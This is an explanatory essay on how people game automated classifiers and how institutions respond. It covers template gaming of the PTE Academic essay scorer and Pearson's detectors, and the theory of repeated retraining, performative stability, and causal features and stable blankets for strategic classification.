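The best-documented case of this kind in essay scoring is PTE Academic, an English test that the education company Pearson launched in 2009. Universities and governments use its scores, for example in applications for permanent residency in Australia, and a computer does most of the marking. One task asks for an argumentative essay of 200 to 300 words. The test has too many possible questions for candidates to memorise a complete essay for each, so they memorise a template, a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic.

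*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) quotes a template that opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap. A good template provides rare vocabulary, varied sentences and few errors, whoever fills in the gaps. Some templates for the speaking tasks are cruder. Candidates who have to describe an image may begin "I have a beautiful picture in front of me" and then list colours and numbers, which some choose before seeing the picture.

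Pearson's scorer always gave zero to answers that were completely off topic, but a template with the right words in its gaps can look relevant to almost any question. Human raters had trouble too, since a single templated essay may read like an ordinary one. Hughes and Clesham (2024) report in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson white paper, that in 2022, after more than five years of research, the company introduced programs that compare answers with known templates. The programs gave each answer a gaming score between 0 and 1, and any answer scoring above a set threshold got zero marks. This applied to the essay and to two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture.

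Samant and colleagues trained a detector of this type to find responses with significant templated text. The detector matches parts of each response against a list of templates and against the question, then measures how much text is left over, which is presumably the candidate's own. They used 319 responses that experts had labelled as containing no, some or significant templated text, with 213 for training and the other 106 for testing.

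| 106 test responses | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Significant templated text | 32 | 23 |
| Little or none | 0 | 51 |

All 32 responses that the program flagged were heavily templated, so its precision was 100%. It missed another 23 heavily templated responses, so its recall was 58.2%. Pearson wanted this balance because a false alarm could prevent an honest candidate from getting a visa. But 32 flags is a small sample, and all of them could easily be correct even if the program's flags were wrong several times in every hundred. Some of the missed responses contained templates that were not on the list.

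Hughes and Clesham report a larger check for false alarms. Two people independently judged 2,000 randomly chosen essays and agreed on 1,530. The program had detected gaming in 16 of those where neither person had. Pearson's staff reviewed the 16, found large amounts of known template text in all of them and concluded that the program was right. That is plausible, because a program, unlike a person, can compare an essay with every known template. But the reviewers knew the program's result, and the check left out the 470 essays on which the two people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

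Labelling adds another delay. Samant and colleagues observe that raters often give candidates the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words several times. The earliest examples of a new template are therefore likely to enter the training data labelled as honest essays. Pearson partly avoids this by keeping the template list separate from the trained model, so staff can add a new template without retraining. The list can also keep old templates in case they come back, whereas a moving window of training data eventually drops them.

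### Fewer templates, or different ones?

After the first release, the program flagged a steadily smaller proportion of responses. Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates had switched to templates the program did not know. They confirmed this by checking recent responses and social media, where people were saying that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson released a model updated with the new templates, and the detection rate jumped, then fell again until the next release. Their chart shows this pattern repeating over several months, but omits the actual percentages and dates to protect proprietary information.

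Without the missing numbers, nobody outside Pearson can tell whether the curve shows a fall from 30% of responses to 5% or from 3% to 2.5%, or whether candidates took days or weeks to respond. A detection rate also differs from recall. It is the share of all responses that the program flags, so it falls both when candidates find new templates and when they stop using templates. Suppose that 20% of essays are heavily templated and the program flags 12%. If the rate drops to 6%, half of the candidates it used to catch may have switched to unlisted templates, which would mean the detector is failing, or they may have started to write their own essays, which would mean it is working.

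Some evidence supports the second explanation. Samant and colleagues noticed that, since the first release, more online coaches were telling candidates that a template alone would not get a high score, and that they had to write about the question, put more than single words in the gaps and check their grammar. Some of the fall probably reflects candidates who followed this advice and wrote more of the essay themselves.

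Candidates giving up templates is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the detection rate jumped each time Pearson released an update. If candidates had stopped using templates, a longer list would have caught few more essays. Inspection of the responses also found new templates. But an update may make the detector more sensitive as well as extending its list, and it would then flag some essays that the old version was designed to let through. Running each new version on essays from before its release would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would show how many templates the old version had missed and when they first appeared. Samant and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

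Their interpretation seems right about the direction of the response but doesn't show how large it was. Some candidates switched templates, and others probably relied on them less. Either way, the detector's performance just after a release did not reliably predict how much it would catch a few months later.

### Adding human markers

Pearson responded by continuing to look for new templates and bringing in more people. Its staff search websites and social media, and a program compares large numbers of real responses to find passages that many candidates share. The program needs no labels and can find a template that nobody has posted publicly, but only after enough candidates have used it.

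In 2024 Pearson added human marking of content for the two speaking tasks. The marker sees whether the program found significant, some or little evidence of gaming. If the human and automatic scores differ, a senior marker decides. In a trial with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human markers correlated at 0.95. Hughes and Clesham expect honest candidates to notice no difference, which fits that result. We can learn less from the trial about gaming, because the markers could not see the program's evidence.

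Pearson (2025) announced further changes from 7 August 2025, including human experts working alongside AI to detect copied or unoriginal answers. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a person and a program now both mark the content of answers to seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. If their marks disagree, a second person decides. Pronunciation and fluency are still marked only by a program.

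A human marker doesn't need an update to judge whether an essay with an unfamiliar opening answers the question, so a new template is less useful from its first day. But markers reading one essay at a time can't see what thousands of other candidates wrote, and in Pearson's checks they disagreed about gaming in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the responses. Hughes and Clesham expect highly motivated candidates to learn to game new question types too, given time.

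### When gradual drift is a fair assumption

Many classifiers work on data that nobody is trying to change. Helmbold and Long give the example of an assembly line whose machines slowly go out of alignment, where the factory can use their bounds to decide how often to inspect its products. Gama and colleagues mention a sensor that wears out. Neither the machines nor the sensor react to updates to the classifier, so training on a recent window of data works much as the theory predicts.

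The assumption that drift is gradual can hold even when there are adversaries. *ADAPT* (2025) found that two well-known collections of malicious Android apps typically changed gradually, although the apps' developers had good reason to avoid detection. The explanation may be the same as for spam, where many independent senders adapted at different speeds, so spam as a whole changed more slowly than any one sender could.

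Exam candidates are less independent, since thousands of them follow the same coaches and influencers. When those coaches decide that a template has stopped working, many candidates can drop it within the same few weeks. People may also change tactics together in response to a rule that everyone can read, or to a large provider's filter that merits a spammer's full attention.

Developers can check their records for signs that people are adapting to each release. If accuracy declines at about the same rate whether or not an update has just come out, a training window suited to gradual drift is probably good enough. If accuracy keeps falling soon after each release, a shorter window will help developers recover sooner, but each new version will still be trained on responses to the previous one.

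## When repeated retraining settles and when it cycles

If an institution keeps retraining a classifier, each new version may change people's behaviour so much that it soon needs replacing, or the changes may shrink until retraining makes no difference. Either can happen in the single-feature worked example, depending on how much people differ in their ability to game the classifier.

### Later rounds of the worked example

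In that example, people with gaming ability g add g times the feature's weight to the feature, and the institution subtracts a constant to correct for the average increase. If b is the weight in use and σ² is the variance of g, gaming adds σ²b² to the feature's variance, which is 2 on honest data. Refitting then gives:

```
new weight = Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = 1 / (2 + σ²b²)
```

With the earlier mix of g = 2 and g = 6, σ² is 4, and the first refit lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.33. People then game less, so the next data are more informative and the weight rises to 0.41. Gaming increases again, and the weight falls to 0.37 before eventually settling near 0.385.

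Suppose half the people never game and the other half have g = 20, so σ² is 100. The table gives each weight's error on the data that weight produces, after subtracting the constant. Ignoring the feature would give an error of 1.

| Round | Weight, σ² = 4 | Error in use | Weight, σ² = 100 | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 5.30 |
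| 4 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Eventually | 0.385 | 0.61 | 0.46 and 0.04 in turn | 4.83 and 0.92 |

With σ² = 100, the institution alternates between trusting the feature and ignoring it. Testing before release does not help, because hardly anyone games the feature while its weight is 0.04. A weight of 0.46 has an error of only 0.54 on data from that period, but 4.83 once the institution deploys it.

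A stable weight exists in this case too. At 0.185 the error is 0.82, and refitting would return 0.185 again. But retraining moves away from it unless it starts there exactly. Near the stable weight, each round multiplies the remaining distance by a fixed factor:

```
next distance ≈ −[2σ²b² / (2 + σ²b²)] × current distance
```

The minus sign means the weight overshoots at each retraining. The factor is about 0.46 when σ² = 4, so the overshoots shrink to zero, and about 1.26 when σ² = 100, so they grow until the weight alternates between the two values in the table. The factor reaches 1 when σ²b² = 2, at σ² = 32. Retraining therefore settles only if, at the stable weight, gaming contributes less to the feature's variance than the label and the noise together.

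### The general condition

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, put this problem in a general form. They write θ for a model's parameters, such as the weights of an essay scorer, and D(θ) for the distribution of features and labels that results from deploying it. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss, or error, on the data that the last model produced:

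```
next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)
```

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to its own D(θ), so retraining returns it unchanged. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ε | How far the data move when the model changes | W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ |
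| Strong convexity, γ | How sharply the loss curves upwards | loss(θ′) ≥ loss(θ) + slope(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² |
| Smoothness, β | How much a change in a data point z can change the slope of the loss | ‖slope(z; θ) − slope(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖ |

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β.

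To see why, imagine two institutions that face the same population and deploy models a distance d apart. Their data then differ by at most εd. Smoothness means that, at any given model, the slope of the average loss differs by at most βεd between the two datasets. The second institution's retrained model has a slope of zero on its own data, so on the first institution's data its slope is at most βεd. But strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for every unit of distance from the best model. The two retrained models can therefore be at most βεd/γ apart:

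```
distance after retraining ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance before
```

If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the two models closer together, and a standard theorem guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged. With a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds bring any model at least a hundred times closer to that model. With a ratio of 0.9, this can take 44 rounds, or more than three and a half years for a company that retrains monthly.

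A price forecast shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose investors act on a forecast θ, and the price becomes 1 + εθ. For squared error in this problem, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and keeps rising, because no stable forecast exists. With ε = 2, it gives 1, 3, 7, 15, moving away from the stable forecast of −1.

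Retraining can fail in a different way, by cycling, when people react suddenly to a forecast. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. This might describe drivers who avoid a road if an app says it will probably be jammed. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses, are not strongly convex in the required sense without an added penalty. (The threshold of 32 in the worked example was calculated directly, so it doesn't depend on this theorem.) People also often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, as schools do when they help students whose predicted chance of graduating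 falls below a set level. Farina and Perdomo call the usual limits on a model's influence necessary in theory but "patently false in practice" in a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted. A logistic regression predicted the probability of default from a weighted sum of ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of them: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant shifted each of these three features by ε times the model's weight on it, in whichever direction lowered their predicted risk. These changes were all gaming, because they did not affect the applicant's actual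 chance of default.

Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε, the number of standard deviations a feature moves when a weight rises by 1, was small. When ε was large, the weights oscillated. With the settings used, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.03, and only the smallest value tested, 0.01, met that condition. Retraining also settled in some cases that the theorem does not cover.

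The oscillation may be weaker evidence about real lenders than it seems. All the simulated applicants had the same gaming ability, and the worked example showed that subtracting a constant is enough to correct for gaming in that case. But the loss in the simulation penalised every parameter, so no constant could adjust freely. With a free constant, the first retraining would have absorbed the shift without changing the weights and produced a stable model.

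### Stable but not the most accurate

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. In the worked example with σ² = 4, the stable weight of 0.385 has an error of 0.615, while the weight of 0.333 from the second round of retraining has an error of 0.605. An institution that knew how people would respond could choose a weight with a lower error in advance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to change them.

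The model with the lowest error in use isn't always the one we would want, either. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin can also describe lending. Suppose 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would default at the same interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts a higher risk, and the higher rate raises the risk of default by a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. Predictions below 50% lower the risk in the same way. The stable model predicts a 63.3% risk for the first group, and 63.3% of them default. The model with the lowest error predicts 70%, and 65% default. Its predictions are exaggerated, but they push the groups' default rates further apart, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In this example, it means that borrowers in the first group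 are charged more and default more often than under the stable model.

When people respond weakly, the two models must be close. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, for a strongly convex loss that changes only gradually with the data, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ. There is no such guarantee when people respond strongly, and Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which a stable model has the highest possible error once deployed.

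A developer can easily check whether a model is stable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the developer only has to retrain on data collected while the model is in use and see whether the model changes. Confirming that a model has the lowest error in use is harder, because the developer would need to know how people would respond to every other model.

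### Stability by averaging over rounds

If retraining keeps cycling, an institution could look for the stable model another way. With one weight, a few trials between 0.04 and 0.46 would easily lead to 0.185. With many weights, the search may be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem for which no fast method is known. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift in proportion to the weights.

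Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by having the institution draw at random from a set of models instead of using a single one. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture produces.

Such mixtures come from no-regret algorithms. Over many rounds, these do almost as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight, even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the current model. People responding to a classifier can do no more harm than such an opponent. So if an institution runs one of these algorithms for many rounds and then draws at random from all the models it deployed, no single model would have done noticeably better on the same data. The mixture is therefore stable, apart from some sampling error, which Farina and Perdomo show averages out. The proof needs no assumption about how people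 respond, and it holds even if their response depends on earlier models. This matters for cases like Pearson's essay templates, where going back to an old detector would not have brought back the old essays.

Retraining on only the latest data is not a no-regret algorithm. In the cycle with σ² = 100, its average error is 2.88, while a constant weight of 0.08 would have had an error of 0.92 on the same data. Training on the data from all rounds so far is a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses, and it also works well in the worked example. If the institution first subtracts each round's average, the weight goes 0.50, 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and slowly approaches the stable value of 0.185. The old data keep the institution from overreacting to the latest round here, although they are a burden when a filter has to catch up with a new trick.

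In the traffic example, training on all past outcomes gives forecasts of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, which approach one half. This stops the runaway alternation, but a forecast of one half doesn't help a driver. A mixture of models can also be hard to defend in exam marking, because two identical essays could get different marks depending on which model the program drew at random.

The number of deployments required is another obstacle. For general convex losses, the guaranteed gap from stability shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of deployments, so a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments. A large platform might deploy only a few dozen models a year. The second paper by Farina and Perdomo describes a method that repeatedly narrows the range of candidate models and needs roughly d·log(1/gap) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. For ten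 parameters and a gap of 0.01, that is about 46, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in their mixture is itself stable, so the institution no longer has to choose one at random.

All of this becomes harder if several institutions retrain on data they jointly influence. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) found that even simple systems of this kind can go from optimal behaviour to chaos, though its model leaves out features that respond to the classifier.

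### Hardt's stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a single model can settle even when its influence is very strong, provided that the influence takes a particular form. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives those with high predictions more prominence, so that people watch them longer. Hardt assumes that the expected label for features x is a fixed signal s(x), such as the quality of the video, plus a multiple k of the prediction h(x):

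```
expected label given x = s(x) + k·h(x)
```

The platform adds a penalty to the squared loss, equal to δ times the square of each prediction. Developers usually add such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns. Here the penalty weakens the feedback. Retraining gives:

```
new h(x)    = [s(x) + k·h(x)] / (1 + δ)
stable h(x) = s(x) / (1 + δ − k)
```

Retraining converges from any starting point if k lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With k = 3 and no penalty (δ = 0), predictions that start at zero grow to 1, 4 and 13 times the signal and keep growing. With δ = 6, they are 0.14, 0.20 and 0.23 times the signal, and they settle at 0.25 times. The platform then ranks the videos correctly by quality. Its predictions are much too low, because people watch for 1.75 times the signal, but the platform can calculate k from three successive models and correct the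 scale.

Without the penalty, the only stable model for k = 3 predicts minus half the signal. It ranks the videos in reverse order of quality, and the resulting watch times match its predictions. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can eliminate meaningful stable models, but this one is not worth keeping.

### Does the assumption fit gaming?

Hardt's assumption suits a bank that charges more interest to customers with a high predicted risk, because the prediction changes the label. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that customers may also change their payment patterns to look safer. Their risk then stays the same, but the relationship between the features and risk changes.

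Hardt allows a model to change how common each combination of features is, almost without limit, but the expected label for a given combination has to keep the form above. Gaming can break this condition because it changes who has that combination.

An example with two features shows the difference. Each feature equals the label plus independent noise, and the label and both noises have a variance of 1. On honest data, each feature gets a weight of 1/3. If people can game only the first feature, and their gaming ability has a variance of 9, the best weights after one round are 0.20 for the first feature and 0.40 for the second. Hardt's formula cannot produce this change because the signal and the deployed model both weight the features equally, so adding any multiple of one to the other would leave the weights equal.

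Retraining still settles in this example, at weights of about 0.25 and 0.38. Someone with feature values of 3 and 0 would have ranked above someone with 0 and 2 on honest data, but now ranks slightly below. The new ranking is better for the new data, because the first feature has become less informative, but Hardt's conclusion that retraining recovers the direction of the signal doesn't hold here. Hardt also analyses feedback that varies with the features, and finds that the stable model then need not point in the signal's direction. That analysis still assumes the response is linear in the prediction, whereas in the worked example the new weight is 1/(2 + σ²b²).

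Regularisation can still reduce gaming by shrinking the scores, so that people gain less from raising them. In this example, Hardt's penalty at δ = 2 makes all the scores about a third as large. The first feature's stable weight is then 91% of the second's, compared with 65% without the penalty, so the ranking is closer to what it would be without gaming. This works for a scholarship paid in proportion to the score. It doesn't work if a university admits the hundred highest scorers, because dividing every score by three doesn't change who gets in or how much admission is worth.

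## When a feature must be a cause of the label

In the last example, retraining moved weight from a feature people could game to one they couldn't. A developer who knew which features would stay informative could choose them before anyone responded to the classifier. The usual advice is to use only causes of the label. This is roughly right for features people can change, but some causes become misleading once people respond, and some effects stay informative.

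### The exact condition

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's colour and number of safety features. Drivers can get a cheaper quote by choosing another colour or adding safety features, but only the safety features change their chance of making a claim.

Suppose that 10% of drivers whose cars have two safety features make a claim each year, compared with 6% of those whose cars have four. Some drivers with two then add two more because the insurer rewards it. If 6% of them make a claim each year afterwards, four features still indicate a 6% risk, however many drivers add them. If their risk falls only to 8%, the average for cars with four features rises from 6% towards 8% as more drivers make the change. If the insurer rewarded a car colour instead, drivers who switched to it would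 still have a 10% risk.

In general, a feature that people gain by changing keeps its relation to the label only if changing it moves the label as the classifier predicts:

```
average label of people who move from x to x′
    = average label of people who were at x′ already
```

If this holds for every group that might move and every change it might make, adaptation cannot change the average label at any feature value. If it fails for some group, that group can change the average at x′ by moving there. The relation might still hold by chance, for example if two groups' errors cancel out. The condition doesn't apply to features that nobody can change or that nobody gains by changing.

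### When causes meet the condition

Suppose the label is Y = X + U, where X is the feature and U is everything else that affects the label. If U averages zero and is independent of X, people with X = 3 have an average label of 3. Someone who moves from X = 1 to X = 3 keeps the same U. Since U also averages zero among people who started at X = 1, the movers end up with an average label of 3 too.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, prove this for classification in general. If a classifier uses only causes of the label, and these are independent of any hidden causes, then adaptation produces only covariate shift. When people change their features, their labels change too, so the distribution of feature values shifts but the probability of each label given those values stays the same.

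A feature must be a direct cause of the label if people can also change the steps between the two. A driving course may reduce claims by getting people to slow down, but it becomes a weaker sign of safety if other drivers slow down without taking it. The feature also has to measure the cause at the right time. Kühne and colleagues cite a study in which an insurer temporarily monitored drivers to set their premiums. The drivers changed how they drove during that period, and the predictions got worse. Next year's claims depend on how people drive that year, which the insurer had not measured.

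A classifier can make larger errors even when the relation between features and label stays the same, because some labels are harder to predict than others. Suppose a preparation course raises candidates' chance of passing an exam from 10% to 50%, and the classifier predicts both probabilities correctly. Its mean squared error for these candidates still rises from 0.09 to 0.25, because a pass-or-fail outcome is hardest to predict when both results are equally likely.

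The fitted rule may also be wrong about feature values that were rare or absent in training. If no training essay had more than three examples and each example raised the mark, a fitted line will keep rising for an essay with twelve. Horowitz and Rosenfeld created this problem in an experiment with real spam data and simulated responses. Increasing one feature improved the true label within the range of the training data but worsened it beyond that range. They tested a classifier that anticipated people's changes but assumed that labels would stay the same. It would have been right 91% of the time if they had, but it was right 84% of the time because 7% of cases changed from a good label to a bad one.

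### A cause that misleads

Being a cause is not enough if something hidden influences both the feature and the label. Let X be how much a pupil practises writing, Y the quality of the pupil's writing, and U the pupil's interest in it, which nobody measures. Interested pupils practise more, and they also improve in other ways, for instance by reading. If U and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1:

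```
X = U + noise
Y = X + U

Var(X)    = 1 + 1 = 2
Cov(X, Y) = Var(X) + Cov(X, U) = 2 + 1 = 3

fitted slope                   = 3/2 = 1.5
effect on Y of raising X by 1  = 1
```

In the old data, each extra unit of practice comes with half a unit of extra interest on average, so the slope is 1.5. A pupil who practises one more unit because a scorer rewards it gains no extra interest, so predicted quality rises by 1.5 but actual quality rises by only 1.

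In Miller and colleagues' terms this is improvement, because the pupils do write better, but the predictions still get worse. Suppose the extra practice varies between pupils with a variance of 2 and is unrelated to their interest. The old rule's mean squared error then rises from 0.50 to 1.00, even after the developer corrects for the average increase in practice. Refitting the rule lowers its slope to 1.25 and its error to 0.75. The remaining increase in error lasts as long as pupils behave this way, because practice is now a weaker sign of interest.

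The slope can also be too low. If schools give extra lessons mainly to pupils who are struggling, the data will understate how much the lessons help. A classifier that used attendance at these lessons as a feature would then underrate pupils who signed up to raise their scores.

Measuring the confounder would solve the problem. With both practice and interest as features, each gets a weight of 1, and extra practice raises the prediction by the right amount. But the measure of interest has to be hard to fake, so a questionnaire about whether pupils love writing would not work.

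Leaving out practice does not strictly solve the problem either. Kühne and colleagues show that when a cause people can change has a hidden confounder and there is nothing else to measure, no choice of features is safe against every change people could make. A rule that leaves out practice predicts the same quality for everyone, which is too low if pupils start to practise more, although the rule gives them no reason to do so.

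### Effects that people cannot alter

Most features that are effects of the label stop predicting it because people can change them without changing the label. For example, web pages used to list keywords in a tag that visitors could not see. Honest owners chose keywords that matched the page's subject, but any owner could add others without changing the page's content. Google stopped using the tag for ranking because so many owners filled it with irrelevant terms.

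An effect of the label can stay informative if people cannot alter it directly. Suppose a company gives job applicants a supervised programming test that 80% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones pass. Passing doesn't make anyone a better programmer, so the result is an effect of skill. But if applicants can't cheat or learn the questions in advance, they can improve their chances only by becoming more skilled, so the test stays informative.

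The meaning of a pass can still change if skill becomes more common. Suppose half of the applicants are skilled, and 80% of those who pass the test are skilled. A new course then raises the share of skilled people among those who take it to 80%. Among course-takers who pass, 94% are skilled. If a company looks only at test results, the share of skilled people among all those who pass will be between 80% and 94%, depending on how many applicants took the course. If the company also records who took it, it can use 94% for course-takers and 80% for everyone else. Those percentages stay the same however popular the course becomes, provided that the course itself causes the difference in skill.

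### Invariant sets and the stable blanket

The course and the test together form what Kühne and colleagues call an invariant set, a set of features whose relation to the label stays the same under every change people can make. The test alone is not invariant, because people can change how common skill is. The direct causes of the label are invariant if people can't set the label directly and no hidden variable influences both the label and those causes.

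The direct causes leave out useful information such as the test result. The stable blanket, an idea Kühne and colleagues take from earlier work on regression, is a larger set that contains:

- the direct causes of the label;
- its direct effects, except those people can alter and any that depend on an altered effect;
- the other direct causes of the effects that remain.

The last group helps interpret the effects. For example, if some applicants took a harder version of the test, the company can learn more from a pass by knowing which version the applicant took.

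Kühne and colleagues prove that, under every change people can make, the best rule based on the stable blanket has the lowest error of all rules that avoid alterable effects and everything downstream of them. Those rules include every rule that uses only the causes. But people may respond differently to different rules, so a rule that always has lower error than another when people respond to both in the same way might still have higher error when they respond to each differently.

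The blanket does at least as well as the causes for two kinds of objective. In the first, people try to make the classifier's error as large as possible. The blanket's error is no larger than that of the causes under any response, so its largest error is no larger either. In the second, people try to maximise their score minus a cost that does not depend on the rule. With either set of features, the average prediction equals the average label under any response, so each response earns the same average score from both rules. People therefore respond to both rules in the same way, and the blanket's error is again no larger.

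This argument applies only if the benefit is proportional to the score. It covers a scholarship that pays by the point, but not an exam where all that matters is passing.

A predictor that uses only the label's causes can do better if people have other objectives. In one of Kühne and colleagues' examples, people can choose between two situations, A and B. In A, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In B, it is 1 with probability one third, and an effect of the label reveals it exactly. People want the average square of the prediction to be small, as drivers might if they minded one large premium more than several small ones.

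| Features used | Average squared prediction in A | In B | What people choose | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 0.25 | 0.11 | B | 0.22 |
| Stable blanket | 0.25 | 0.33 | A | 0.25 |

The blanket predicts perfectly in B, but this makes people avoid B.

The stable blanket can also leave out too much. Suppose that half of all applicants are skilled, and that an interviewer judging them is always right in person but wrong 10% of the time by video. Applicants know whether they are skilled and choose the format. The format is an effect of skill that people can alter, and the interviewer's verdict depends on it, so the blanket excludes both and is left empty. Its rule gives everyone a 50% chance of being skilled, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A rule that treats in-person verdicts as certain and video verdicts as 90% likely to be right has an error of at most 0.09, whatever format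 people choose. This example adds a story to Kühne and colleagues' counterexample to the claim that the blanket is always best.

They also prove that no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the blanket if people can turn the effects they alter into pure noise and no other direct effect of the label depends on those effects. The interview does not meet the second condition.

### Simulations and a light tunnel

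Kühne and colleagues tested these results on simulated data with five features. In the simpler version, each noise term is independent and has a variance of 1:

```
X2 = noise
X1 = 1.1·X2 + 0.3·noise + shift
Y  = X1 + 0.8·X2 + 0.4·noise
X3 = 1.2·Y + 0.5·noise
X4 = 1.4·Y + 0.55·X2 + 0.2·noise + shift
X5 = 1.3·X4 + 0.2·noise
```

People can shift X1, a cause of the label, and X4, an effect of it. The stable blanket is X1, X2 and X3. If everyone raises X4 by the same amount and nobody retrains the rule, the equations imply the following errors.

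| Features used | No shift | X4 raised by 0.5 | X4 raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes (X1, X2) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket (X1, X2, X3) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All five | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Using all five features is by far the best choice when people can make only very small changes. In the experiment, neural networks chose the shifts, either to increase the classifier's error or to lower its predictions. The results followed the same pattern. As the networks were able to make larger shifts, errors stayed constant for the causes and the blanket but rose steeply for all five features.

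In a second version with curved relations, the rules using the blanket and the causes also got somewhat worse. The rule using the causes got worse entirely because it was less accurate at the new feature values, and more training data reduced the problem. For the rule using the blanket, about 80% of the increase in error came from people moving to values where X3 revealed less about the label. More data did not make the rule using all five features stable.

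The other test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and three pairs of sensors. The label was a yes-or-no value calculated from one sensor in the first pair. A program took the place of the people. It had up to 49 settings to choose from, all affecting the third pair, and it picked the one that gave the lowest average prediction. It could lower the predictions only when the rule used all the features, and when it had enough settings to choose from, that rule became the least accurate. Unless the program had very few settings to choose from, the most accurate rule was the one that used the light source's colour settings and the second pair of sensors.

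According to the published diagram of the device, the sensors should have been independent of one another once the light settings were known, so a developer relying on it would have left out the second pair. The data contradicted the diagram. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden influence such as background light. They handled it with a method from Xiang (2026), *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, which puts the second pair in the blanket. The rule based on the wrong diagram was still stable, but less accurate than it could have been.

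A method that used no diagram also found the best set of features, by looking for those whose relation to the label was the same in three sets of training data collected under different conditions. But an essay scorer's old data contains no gaming, so a relation that holds throughout it may still fail after deployment.

### What a classifier loses by using only causes

A classifier that uses only causes of the label ignores other features that help to predict it, which can make it less accurate when people aren't adapting. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared feature sets on 16 real tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes in a racial group that was not in the training data. In every task, using all the features was more accurate than using only the causes, on the new group as well as the old. Adding effects of the label to the causes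 also helped. For example, high blood pressure can be an effect of diabetes, and it remains a useful sign in a new group.

These shifts were differences between populations, not responses to a classifier, so we can't infer from the results how well the same features would predict if people gained by changing them. Nastl and Hardt also had to judge which features were causes, and they deliberately chose few. In their simulations, models that used only the causes did best once the shift was strong enough, which fits the table above.

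*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier that uses only causes of the label can sometimes reach zero error after people adapt. Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus help from their family comes to at least 30,000 a year. The help is either nothing or 10,000, and the bank can't observe it. Everyone with an income of 30,000 or more repays, and nobody below 20,000 does. Between these amounts, repayment depends on whether the family helps.

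Suppose the bank lends only to people with an income of at least 30,000, and everyone with an income between 20,000 and 30,000 can raise it to 30,000 and finds the loan worth the effort. They all do so, and they all repay. People below 20,000 either reach 30,000 and repay, or stay where they are and are rightly refused. The bank makes no mistakes, although it would have turned away some good borrowers before anyone adapted. It also makes none if people become willing to make more effort. But if they can raise their income by only 5,000, the bank still wrongly refuses people between 20,000 and 25,000 who have help from their families.

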